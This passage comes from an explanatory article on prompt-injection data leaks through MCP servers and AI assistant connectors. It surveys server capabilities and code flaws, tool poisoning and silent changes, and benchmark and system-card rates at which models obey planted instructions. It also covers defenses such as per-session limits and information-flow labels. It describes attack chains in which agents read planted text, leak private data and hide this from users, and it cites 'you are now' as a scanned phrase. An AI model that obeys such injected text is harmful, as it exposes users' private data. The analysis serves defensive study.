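The warning about MCP Apps is more persuasive. This optional extension lets servers display web pages inside the assistant. Kale describes an attacker who stores a script through an MCP tool. If the app later displays the stored text without removing the script, the script runs in the user's assistant. Pik adds that a malicious server could imitate a code editor's login prompt and collect the password without needing to mislead the model.

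According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, hosts run these pages in a sandbox and can review their templates in advance. Anything a page does through the host requires the same consent process as a tool call. These measures limit what a planted script can do, but a user who has just typed a password into a convincing form will probably approve sending it. Pik doesn't demonstrate such an attack. If the server is malicious, the password goes straight to the attacker, but someone who has only planted a script on a legitimate server still needs a way to get the password out.

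## How many published servers make such leaks possible

Researchers surveying published MCP servers have reported risk figures from under 1% to more than 90%, mainly because they count different things. Some count servers that offer one of the capabilities a leak requires, such as reading files or sending mail. Others look for ordinary code flaws, such as a missing login check or a database query that an attacker can alter. But a user's exposure to the leaks described so far depends on which tools are combined in one session, and therefore on what that user has installed.

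Code flaws and the three conditions for a leak can occur separately. A carefully written mail server may have no flaws and still meet all three conditions, while a server that looks up train times may have a serious flaw but no access to private data.

### Capabilities on 1,360 servers

Zhao and colleagues made the most direct count of capabilities. They collected servers from two directories, Pulse MCP and MCP Market, and from a public list called Awesome MCP Servers. They kept only servers that a user can start with `npx` or `uvx`, two commands that download and run a package. This left 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools. For each tool, they wanted to know whether it could fetch text from sources an attacker might control, read private data, or send text to an outside address. The count went like this:

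1. A program connected to every server and recorded each tool's name, description and arguments.
2. A language model judged from these records which capabilities each tool had. Three reviewers checked its judgments and settled disagreements by majority vote. This stage flagged 5,666 tools.
3. Another program had the code editor Cursor run the flagged tools, with planted test data where possible. A language model read the logs, and the reviewers checked its conclusions. They confirmed 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of the total.

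The confirmed tools belonged to 370 servers, or 27.2%. Of these tools, 487 can bring in outside text, 406 can read private data and 190 can send data out. Only 19 have more than one of these capabilities, and two have all three. One of those two runs any command it receives, so it can download a web page, print a local file and upload the result.

Two servers also have all three capabilities. (The published breakdown of servers adds up to 368 instead of 370, and it implies totals for two of the capabilities that differ by one from those in the text. Differences this small don't affect any conclusion.)

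Zhao and colleagues call the confirmed tools exploitable, but a tool that reads a file when the model calls it is working as intended. The 27.2% figure means that about a quarter of the servers could supply one part of a leak. A user who avoided all of them would have an assistant that can do very little.

The count is also probably too low. Some flagged tools dropped out in the third stage because they didn't do what their descriptions suggested, but others dropped out because the researchers couldn't test them. About 30% of the servers needed accounts or tokens that were hard to get, for example because the service required a credit card or a company login. Others were complicated to set up or didn't run reliably. Servers that require an account often give access to private data, so the untested ones may well include many that make leaks possible. If every flagged tool worked as described,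 the share would be 46% instead of 8.7%.

The overlap counts look especially low. Only 11 tools are counted as both bringing in outside text and reading private data, yet any tool that reads a mailbox does both, because strangers can send mail to it. The breakdown by category lists only three of the 54 communication and email servers as able to bring in outside text. But when Zhao and colleagues ran trial attacks, they used one Microsoft 365 server's mail tools to bring in outside text, read private data and send it out. The count of two servers that meet all three conditions by themselves is therefore almost certainly too low.

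The count omits some well-known servers because its restriction to `npx` and `uvx` excludes servers that run only on a remote machine, including many vendors' connectors.

### Ten servers drawn at random

Even if very few servers have all three capabilities, a user can easily end up with all three by connecting several servers. According to Zhao and colleagues, 128 of the 1,360 servers can bring in outside text, 155 can read private data and 96 can send data out.

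The chance that none of the ten can bring in outside text is (1,232/1,360)¹⁰, or 37.2%. The chance that none can read private data is 29.8%, and the chance that none can send data out is 48.1%. Subtracting all three from 100% subtracts some draws twice, namely those that lack two capabilities, so the calculation has to add these back. They come to 10.1% for entry and private data, 17.1% for entry and exit, and 13.6% for private data and exit. Draws that lack all three capabilities, 4.3% of the total, then need one final subtraction:

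1 − (0.372 + 0.298 + 0.481) + (0.101 + 0.171 + 0.136) − 0.043 ≈ 0.21

About one random set of ten in five therefore covers all three capabilities. The chance rises quickly with the number of servers:

| Servers drawn | Chance of covering all three capabilities |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 4% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 20 | 60% |

Users choose servers to suit a job rather than at random, and many jobs require all three capabilities. In their trials, Zhao and colleagues used a web fetcher, a file reader and a mail sender, which they regard as a typical setup for office work. Together, these three popular servers have all the capabilities a leak needs, which would almost never be true of three servers picked at random.

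Users may already have some of the capabilities a leak requires before they connect a server. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes how hosts such as Cursor offer the model built-in tools, including ones that read files, alongside those from servers. For a Cursor user, the servers therefore need to add only an entry for an attacker's instructions and an exit for the data.

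Connecting many servers may not make such a leak possible. Someone who connects ten design tools, for example, may have no way to bring in a stranger's text. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) also report in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* that 80.9% of the 341 MCP clients they found in public directories support a connection to only one server. However, that figure counts applications, not users, and widely used hosts such as Cursor and Claude Desktop accept many servers at once.

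The 21% is therefore not an estimate of the share of users who are exposed. That share could be far higher among people who use an assistant for office work, and lower among people who use one for a single narrow purpose.

### Code flaws in the official registry

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) is the largest recent survey of code flaws in MCP servers. In August 2026, the official public MCP registry listed 21,643 servers. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of them, about two thirds, and scanned it for 31 text patterns that suggest a weakness. The scan found at least one match in 15.2% of these servers and at least one high-severity match in 11.1%.

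A text pattern can show that a program runs a system command, but often not whether an attacker could control that command. Kraishan therefore checked 294 of the findings by hand, 42 from each of seven classes. Only 165, or 56%, were real. The scanner was much better at some classes than others, so Kraishan multiplied each class by its own share of real findings. For the high-severity classes with any findings, this gives:

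| Weakness | Servers flagged | Findings that were real | Corrected share of servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated network exposure | 9.57% | 71% | 6.83% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 17% | 0.18% |
| Token passthrough | 0.68% | 79% | 0.54% |

Few servers had more than one kind of finding, so the corrected shares can be added to give Kraishan's estimate of roughly 7.6%. Nearly all of it comes from servers that accept connections from any network, switch off authentication or let any website contact them. An attacker who can reach such a server over the network can exploit it without getting any text into a model's context. The 7.6% is therefore a poor measure of leaks through planted text.

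Token passthrough, the forbidden practice of forwarding a client's token to another service, appears to be rare, but the scanner may have missed much of it. Kraishan checked 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, and two of them contained token passthrough. Kraishan calls this miss rate small, which it would be for a common weakness, but the scanner flagged only 98 servers for token passthrough. The scan covered almost 249,000 files, and if the 120 files are typical, it missed token passthrough in about 4,000 of them. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but the true share of servers with token passthrough could be several times 0.54%.

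The scan also covered mostly obscure software. The median server in the registry has one star on GitHub, where users give stars to projects they like or want to follow. If a few popular servers get most of the use, the percentage of servers with findings may be far from the percentage of users affected. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's stars and its number of findings, although the most popular tenth of servers had the fewest high-severity findings (7.5%).

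### Servers without OAuth

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested running servers on the internet in July 2026 instead of reading their source code. Padilla searched eleven sources for possible addresses and confirmed 640 MCP servers by sending each a standard opening message. A program then ran a series of tests on 414 of them and found that 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth.

A server without OAuth may still require an API key or a fixed token, so the 91.8% were not necessarily all open to anyone. Padilla notes this difference, but later in the paper calls 91.8% the rate of "unauthenticated servers". A better figure comes from one of the scans before the tests, on 21 July, in which 106 of 464 confirmed servers, or 23%, offered tools that anyone could call without a credential.

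The way Padilla chose the 414 servers also pushes the percentage up. Padilla did not test servers that answered the greeting with an authentication error. This made servers with properly enforced logins more likely to be excluded, so the 91.8% applies mainly to servers that answered without a login. Padilla also cites an earlier scan of 7,973 remote servers, most of which lacked OAuth credentials too, so the lack of OAuth is probably widespread even if this percentage is too high.

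The risk from a missing login depends on what the server can access. A public server for weather forecasts may not need one. A server that holds its owner's database password and accepts requests from anyone is a serious leak, though the attacker can call its tools directly and doesn't need an assistant. Requiring OAuth would stop strangers from calling the server directly, but an email with planted instructions could still lead the owner's assistant to call it.

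Padilla also counted 687 tools that seemed to run system commands without requiring a credential, judging mostly by names such as `bash_execute`. Such a tool can meet all three conditions, as in the count by Zhao and colleagues, who confirmed only two. However, the tools Padilla counted run on the server's computer, so they give access to the files there, not those on a connecting user's computer.

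Padilla's most reliable results are the 68 vulnerabilities that passed a manual check. One let an attacker alter a document search's database query, and another let a web fetcher reach an internal service that gives cloud computers their credentials. Padilla reported them to the developers, and 19 are now public. The other counts come from automated tests whose error rates Padilla has not yet measured.

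Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later. Many of these were probably experiments or test versions that never had regular users.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

Surveys disagree most about tool poisoning. Kraishan found no cases on 14,353 servers. Li and Gao found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions in mid-2025. Padilla reports tool poisoning on 47 of 414 servers (11%).

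Padilla's category is much broader than the others. It includes descriptions that match any of 47 typical phrases, such as "you are now", which can also occur in legitimate text. It also includes servers that changed their list of tools between two requests without notifying the client. A rug pull would look like this, but so would an update that an honest developer released between the requests. Padilla doesn't say how many of the 47 cases contained instructions that could harm a user.

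Kraishan's finding of no cases among 14,353 servers is better evidence, but slightly weaker than it looks. Kraishan calculates from it that at most 0.027% of servers are likely to be affected, but the scanner extracted tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. If the calculation covers only those 4,238, the limit rises to about 0.09%, or roughly one in 1,100. The scanner also looked for openly worded instructions, such as an order to hide something from the user, so it would miss disguised ones.

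Even so, crude tool poisoning seems to be very rare in the official registry. This fits the known cases. Invariant Labs built its poisoned tools for demonstrations, and the malicious postmark-mcp package stole email through its code, not its description. Even a rare malicious server can do damage if it imitates a popular one.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

Surveys can start from very different counts of servers, even before they check for flaws. Li and Gao collected 67,057 entries from six registries in the summer of 2025. At around the same time, Guo and colleagues surveyed six directories, four of which Li and Gao also used, and counted 8,060 valid servers after removing duplicates, empty projects, inactive copies and entries without working code. Only 26% of the servers listed in the directory MCP Market passed this check.

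Some of the remaining 8,060 may not be MCP servers either. Guo and colleagues report that 21.9% had not been updated for more than a year. But Anthropic had released MCP less than a year before they collected their data, so nobody outside the company should have had an MCP server that old. The list may include older projects that have little to do with MCP, or some of the dates may be wrong.

Li and Gao found exploitable code flaws in 833 servers. They looked for these flaws only on servers from four of the six registries, so the true percentage is higher than the 1.2% obtained by dividing by all 67,057 servers. The four registries had 52,539 entries, some of them probably duplicates, since many servers appear in more than one directory.

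Researchers also disagree about what counts as a risk. Guo and colleagues looked for "sensitive" functions, including ones that open a file or request a web page. A server that connects an assistant to files or an online service can hardly work without such functions, so finding them doesn't show whether the code is safe. The paper's results also differ, from 11.2% of servers in the introduction to 51% (4,095 servers) in the main text. The introduction may use a narrower definition, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

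Finally, scanners make mistakes at different rates. Kraishan's scanner overstated command injection by a factor of six but hardly overstated unpinned dependencies (other software whose version the server doesn't fix). Two teams with different scanners could report very different percentages for the same code. Kraishan makes this point about an earlier survey by Hasan and colleagues, who found general vulnerabilities on 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers. Its closeness to Kraishan's corrected 7.6% may well be a coincidence, because most of the 7.6% is network exposure.

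Averaging these percentages would make no sense because they measure different things. A registry operator can use Kraishan's results to decide which weaknesses to look for first. The results of Zhao and colleagues are better suited to judging how easily an assistant can acquire all three capabilities.

### Servers that change after publication

Many servers change soon after they are surveyed. The official registry keeps old versions of its entries, so Kraishan could compare them. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, their packages or their network address. For 40.6%, at least one change was "silent", meaning that the text or the destination changed while every identifier stayed the same.

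Most of the silent changes are new wording in a server's general description, where even a typo correction counts as a change, so their total is not a count of rug pulls. The registry does not include the tool descriptions that reach the model, so it would not show if a developer rewrote one to include malicious instructions.

A more worrying change is a new network address under the same name, because it could mean that someone else now runs the server. Kraishan found this for 370 servers, or 4.2%. (Zhao and colleagues also report a figure of 370 servers, but for something unrelated.) Kraishan says that most of these moves are surely routine, such as a change of hosting company, but that neither the registry nor the user's host can distinguish them from a takeover. However, Li and Gao explain that a host stores a remote server's address in its configuration file, so it would normally keep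 contacting the old address until somebody updates the file.

Kraishan also found that among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that when a user checks a server at installation, it has typically already changed that same day. But developers often notice mistakes just after publishing, and few people will have installed a server in its first hours. More usefully, Kraishan found that servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding, and suggests that both come from careless development. A registry could therefore use silent changes as a warning sign without looking at any code.

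Strangers can also take over some listings. Most servers in the registries that Li and Gao studied were stored on GitHub, and the registries only linked to them. In 212 cases the link was dead and the developer's GitHub account no longer existed, so anyone could register the account name and put a new server at the old address. In another 304 cases the developer had renamed the account. GitHub redirects the old name to the new one only until someone else claims the old name. Li and Gao also found nine GitHub tokens in developers' setup examples on one registry, mcp.so. Five still worked and could have let an attacker add malicious text to a genuine server.

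### Changes to ChatGPT and Claude connectors

OpenAI and Anthropic review the connectors they list, but the connectors can still change later. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports that 931 of 2,517 connectors (37%) changed over about six weeks, from mid-May to the end of June 2026. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors connectors for such changes, so it has an interest in making them sound alarming.

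The title's figure of one change every nine minutes covers all the connectors together. Each connector changed once every 16 days on average, and 63% of them didn't change at all. The changes PromptArmor itemizes add up to only about 3,900, or one every 15 minutes, so the title's figure must include other kinds of change.

It isn't clear where the 2,517 comes from. PromptArmor says it tracked connectors that were already live, but it counted only 1,442 across the two directories in early May and 2,468 at the end of June. The total may include connectors that were added or removed between those dates. If so, PromptArmor watched many of them for less than six weeks, and the share that changed would be higher among those it watched throughout. PromptArmor also counted 535 connectors in Claude's directory at the end of June, while Anthropic reported over 950 MCP servers in July, so the two companies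 were probably counting different things.

Most of the changes are ordinary product development. Developers added 1,686 tools to existing connectors and rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions. A few kinds of change matter more for leaks:

- 21 connectors that could only read gained tools that create, edit or delete content, and some of these can send messages to outsiders.
- Connectors requested 86 new OAuth scopes.
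- 283 connectors began to supply general instructions to the model, through a field that OpenAI had just added to ChatGPT. At the start of May, none did.

A company may have approved a connector because it was read-only, but if the connector later gains a tool for writing, it can let data out. Fewer than 1% of the connectors changed this way, but a company that relies on the restriction needs to know about each one. Users don't always receive new abilities automatically, since a new OAuth scope normally requires their consent. PromptArmor says that changes rarely come with a notice or a new request for consent, but doesn't break this down by kind of change.

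The general instructions also seem mostly harmless, and PromptArmor says that most of them help the model use the connector well. One connector, Aleph, tells the model to call a feedback tool whenever a result is wrong or incomplete. That feedback could send private data from the user's work to Aleph. The mechanism is the same as in tool poisoning, although nobody has attacked the user.

Between mid-May and the end of June, the share of connectors with at least one tool that can write data rose from 38% to 46% in ChatGPT's directory and from 54% to 55% in Claude's. These shares don't show how many of the tools write to places an outsider can read, such as a support ticket.

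PromptArmor has also published a figure that is easy to confuse with these. According to its *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI*, 189 of 487 Claude connectors probably pass requests to a second AI service, for example to summarize a document. A company may have good reasons to object, such as rules about where its data may go, but processing by another supplier doesn't by itself let an attacker read the data.

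### What the surveys leave out

Zhao and colleagues and Kraishan studied published servers, Padilla studied servers reachable over the internet, and PromptArmor studied directories. None of these studies examined the sets of tools that people have connected or counted leaks that had happened to real users. Padilla explicitly excluded attacks in which a planted document leads an assistant to misuse a legitimate server.

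To find out how many people are exposed, a researcher would need to know which tools are available in the same session, including the host's built-in ones, what each credential permits, and whether the user approves each call. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic usage statistics, according to which about 20% of new users and more than 40% of experienced users let the agent run every call without asking. If the people who skip approvals also have the most connections, more of them are exposed than either figure alone would suggest.

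Vendors such as OpenAI and Anthropic run the hosts, so they could count how many of their users combine a mailbox, a file store and a tool for sending data. But a list of installed tools wouldn't show whether outsiders can write to what the assistant reads. A company could count the same combinations among its own staff, and it would also know which of its folders and ticket queues outsiders can write to.

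## How often models follow injected instructions

Published success rates for injection attacks range from 0% to more than 90%, depending on the model, the application, the attacker and the number of attempts. Surveys of tools can't show whether a model would follow a planted instruction. If newer models almost always ignored planted instructions, connecting a mailbox, a file store and a web browser in one session would be much less risky.

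### Ten chains of real tools

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the servers they had surveyed could be used to carry out a complete leak. They combined popular tools into ten chains, each able to bring in outside text, read private data and send that data out. They planted instructions in content that the chain would fetch, then gave the code editor Cursor an ordinary request, such as opening a web page. Cursor picked the model through its "Auto" setting and ran every tool call without asking for approval. A run counted as a success only if the private data reached the intended recipient.

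Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once in ten runs, but only 36 of the 100 total runs leaked data. Individual chains succeeded between 0 and 8 times.

Data leaked most often through a chain of tools that fetched a web page, read a file and sent an email. The chain that never leaked data would have had to copy entries from a work-planning board into a folder name in a music collection. Zhao and colleagues concluded that attacks work better when the tools plausibly belong together. If so, an ordinary office setup is riskier than an odd mixture of servers.

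### Seven models in five applications

For a second experiment, the researchers took the chain that had leaked most often and tried it with seven model settings in up to five applications: Cursor, Cline, Cherry Studio, Claude Code and Codex. They used three styles of injected text and ran each combination five times. Adding up the runs for each model gives:

| Model | Runs with a leak | Share |
|---|---|---|
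| DeepSeek R1 | 45 of 60 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 of 75 | 71% |
| Cursor's "Auto" setting | 9 of 15 | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 of 75 | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 of 75 | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 75 | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0 of 75 | 0% |

How often injected instructions succeed depends heavily on the model. GPT-4.1 leaked data in 9 of 15 runs in Codex but in only 3 of 60 elsewhere, an exception to Zhao and colleagues' claim that a given model behaves similarly in every application. The style of the injected text also made a difference. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, two styles succeeded in 21 of 25 runs each and the third in 11.

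### What zero out of five can show

Five runs give only a rough estimate of how often a model follows injected instructions. At the usual 95% confidence level, a result of 0 out of 5 fits any true rate from 0% to about 45%. A model that obeyed 45% of the time would still resist all five times in about one experiment in twenty, because 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05.

GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each followed the injected instructions in none of 75 runs, which were split into 15 sets of five. Combining the sets lowers the upper limit on each model's rate of following them to about 3.9%. But the runs repeated three styles of text against a single chain of tools, so this limit applies only to similar attacks, and a different attack could succeed much more often.

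*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 40 agent tasks, reports that GPT-5 often treated injected instructions in files and tool results as preconditions of the task and carried them out alongside the requested work. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a failed task would rarely have alerted the user. Across all the models in the benchmark, a language model acting as judge classed an average of 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, while a simpler automatic check classed 15.4% as compromised.

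Collecting more attacks doesn't necessarily solve the problem of small samples, because variants of the same attack add little new information. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. In the research he covers, training on more attacks even left agents easier to hijack.

### Fixed and adaptive attackers

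A fixed test uses the same prewritten attacks on every model. This makes models easy to compare, but the attacks may be old, and developers may have trained their models on similar ones. An adaptive attacker changes the attack based on how the target responds.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks broke most of twelve published defenses. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the finished defense before deciding how to attack it. Anthropic cites the study in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report published with the model) and warns that fixed tests can give a false sense of security.

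OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) shows how much the success rate of injection attacks depends on the attacker. GPT-Red is an internal model that OpenAI trained to find these attacks, rewarding it for each success and rewarding other models for resisting. GPT-Red and human testers attacked GPT-5.1 in the same set of scenarios, which GPT-Red had not seen in training. The humans succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%.

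*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which makes an attack easier than it would be in practice. But an attack counted only if the agent also concealed it from the user, so these rates leave out attacks that a watchful user might have noticed.

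Attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that worked on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. A strong model can therefore look nearly perfect when tested with attacks collected from weak models. Dziemian and colleagues also found that robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability.

### System cards from 2026

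Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran the competition and has since built a benchmark from a new round, together with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. The benchmark consists of 1,130 attacks, chosen after the removal of duplicates because they worked on several models. Anthropic's July system card gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

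| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but it tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is no better. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 27.0% for Sol on a larger Gray Swan set of 1,810 attacks, and 8.5% for the newer GPT-6 Astra with safeguards. Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%, because the attacks differ and Sol did worse on the larger set.

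Failure rates were much lower in OpenAI's internal tests, where Astra failed on 0.21% of indirect injections and Sol on 3.77%. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, Terra failed on 3.32% and Luna on 2.94%. Of the three GPT-5.6 models, Luna was the most robust in OpenAI's test and the least robust in Gray Swan's. OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train its models and to test them, so its internal rates may be lower partly because the models were trained against the same attacker. That training seems to have helped little against Gray Swan's attacks, where GPT-5.5's rate was 20.8%, almost the same as Sol's.

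How often a model follows injected instructions can depend as much on the setting as on the attacker. In another OpenAI test, a browsing agent could find a message board with planted instructions, such as to disclose private information. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behavior. Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did.

OpenAI has retired its separate prompt injection test for connectors because recent models nearly always pass it. VentureBeat reports that the April system card for GPT-5.5 included injection tests only for connectors, and only with attacks OpenAI already knew. Passing such a test is weak evidence that a connected mailbox is safe.

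Outside tests show that Google's models are vulnerable too. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a leaderboard from May 2026, lists attack success rates of 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.7% against Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on the Gray Swan benchmark aren't comparable with other models' results because participants had developed some of the attacks against it. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, which tests agents on business tasks, includes successful attacks on models from every leading provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. It also says that no other known benchmark has included a successful attack on Carbon, which suggests that Carbon is unusually robust.

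### Many attempts on the same scenario

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 against attackers that could try repeatedly. On coding tasks, an automated attacker from Gray Swan had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. When software checked tool results for injected text before the model acted on them, that number dropped to 4. The attacker had been trained on earlier models and not on Opus 5, so one trained against Opus 5 might do better.

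VentureBeat reports that all 200 injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in an earlier coding test. In the July coding test, attacks on the later Opus 4.8 succeeded in 23 of the 40 scenarios. Opus 4.8 may be less resistant to injection, but a stronger attacker seems at least as likely an explanation.

In web browsing, attackers had ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. They succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 scenarios without safeguards and in none with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which also block dangerous tool calls. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* interprets this optimistically. Zero out of 129 is impressive, but at the 95% confidence level it is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 2.3% on similar scenarios. The result also depends on the safeguards, which other applications running the same model may not have.

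The browser test also supports the finding that more capable models aren't necessarily safer. Without safeguards, 29.7% of attack attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded, compared with 0.93% against Sonnet 5.

### One attack in a thousand attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once, and succeeds five times on average. The chance of at least one success passes 50% at attempt 139.

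| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

When success rates are low, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to have the same chance of succeeding at least once against a model that follows injected instructions one-tenth as often. This helps if attempts are expensive, but sending an email costs almost nothing.

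The formula tends to overstate the danger to a single target because real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rates would have been 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, and an attacker who has failed 50 times at a hard one will probably fail the next time too.

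An attacker could also send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim, as Anthropic notes in the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1. At an average success rate of 0.5%, the expected number of leaks is five, whether or not the attempts are independent. But identical emails read by the same model tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, an email works on everyone or on no one, and the chance of any leak is 0.5%.

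Attackers can open an account with the same assistant, test different email texts there, and send only one that works. Radware did much the same with ShadowLeak. Several versions failed before the final one succeeded in every repeated test. An average success rate over many attacks greatly understates the danger of a text selected this way.

### Lower risk, but no security boundary

Falling attack success rates make people safer. In Anthropic's browser test, the rate without safeguards fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5. Real rates should be lower still, because Anthropic chose scenarios in which the model always sees the attack, while a real assistant may never retrieve the attacker's email. TechRepublic makes a similar point about OpenAI's percentages, which don't give the probability of a breach in actual use.

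Anthropic also argues that its adaptive tests deliberately favor the attacker, because a real attacker doesn't know how the victim's assistant is set up and is more likely to be detected after repeated attempts. This argument is fair for a company's customized agent but weaker for a popular product that anyone can practice on. Practice worked well when OpenAI let GPT-Red attack an AI-run vending machine in its office. GPT-Red refined its attacks on a simulation, then achieved all three of its goals on the real machine, including canceling another customer's order. However, OpenAI had supplied a description of the system and a close simulation, which an outsider would have had to build.

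Even a low attack success rate doesn't provide a security boundary, because it is an average over attacks that people have already tried, and attackers look for new ones. By contrast, a database that rejects writes from a read-only account does so however the request is worded. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1% rate against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

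The rate can also rise without the user changing anything, because a different model may answer. Cursor's "Auto" setting chooses the model, and Anthropic's safeguards can reroute a request from Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8, which did far worse than Opus 5 in the adaptive tests. A company that relied on one model's robustness would have to check which model answered each request.

A robust model may reduce the risk to an acceptable level for someone whose assistant rarely reads text from strangers. A help desk that invites text from anyone has less reason to rely on the model's robustness. If 0.2% of attacks succeed, a thousand hostile tickets would produce two leaks on average, and a single leak can expose the customer database if the agent can read a key to it.

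## Limiting what one session may combine

Some defenses restrict which data and tools the model can use together in one session, on the assumption that it will sometimes follow injected instructions. Willison quotes a strict version from a paper on agent design: once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Under that rule, an email assistant could never answer a stranger on its own. Most practical versions therefore forbid only certain combinations, such as reading a private file and then posting in public.

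### One repository per session

After its GitHub demonstration, Invariant Labs proposed a rule that limits each session to one repository. If two calls in a session name different repositories or different owners, the later call is a violation. The rule does not depend on the wording of issues, the model's reasoning, or whether a repository is public or private.

Suppose the owner asks the assistant to fix a typo reported in the Pac-Man repository. The assistant reads the issue, reads the readme file and opens a pull request. All three calls name the same repository, so the rule allows them. In the attack, the assistant reads the issue and then tries to read a private repository. That call names a different repository, so the rule blocks it before any private text enters the context.

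The rule also blocks legitimate work. A developer whose public game crashes because of a private library needs both repositories. He could fix the library in a separate session and describe the bug there in his own words, which would keep the player's text out, but he would be doing part of the job by hand. The rule even prevents comparing two public repositories, where nothing could leak.

Limiting a session to one repository doesn't stop leaks that involve only one repository. If the assistant can also read the user's disk, a planted issue could make it copy a settings file with passwords into a pull request on the Pac-Man repository. The rule would miss this because every repository call would name Pac-Man. A tool that searches all of a user's repositories in a single call would also need separate treatment, because there is no second call to compare. DevClass noted that products like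 Invariant Labs' are not a complete fix.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control is more flexible. It uses labels that record who may read data and whether the data is trusted, like those defined for the results of GitHub's server. When the agent combines two sources, only people allowed to read both may read the result, and the result is untrusted if either source is.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with his unanswered email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has also written to him. Only Alex and the sender may read each email, so only Alex may read both. Once the agent has read both, it can't send Marco a reply without asking Alex.

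Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe two rules for tool calls:

1. The agent may take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the call.
2. The agent may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may also read the data.

The second rule alone doesn't stop an injection, but it limits what the attacker can obtain. For tools that send data out, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) allows a call if it satisfies either rule. This lets a user publish private text on purpose, as long as no untrusted content has entered the context.

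Under this looser version, the repair of the private library would go like this:

| Step | Label on the context afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The developer asks for a repair and a reply | Trusted, public | |
| The agent reads the player's report | Untrusted, public | Allowed |
| The agent reads the private library | Untrusted, private | Allowed |
| The agent saves the repair in the library | Untrusted, private | Allowed |
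| The agent answers the player in public | | Blocked, or sent to the developer for approval |

The agent can do the repair, which the one-repository rule would have prevented, and the developer only has to check the public answer. But the player's report could have contained instructions to sabotage the library. Preventing that requires adding the first rule, and then the agent couldn't save the repair by itself either.

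### Paraphrases and inherited labels

The labels would be easy to evade if they applied only to copied text. A model can turn a salary of 120,000 into "ten thousand a month", a phrase that appears nowhere in the private file. GitHub's scan for credentials in tool calls checks content, so it can recognize a key but not a reworded salary.

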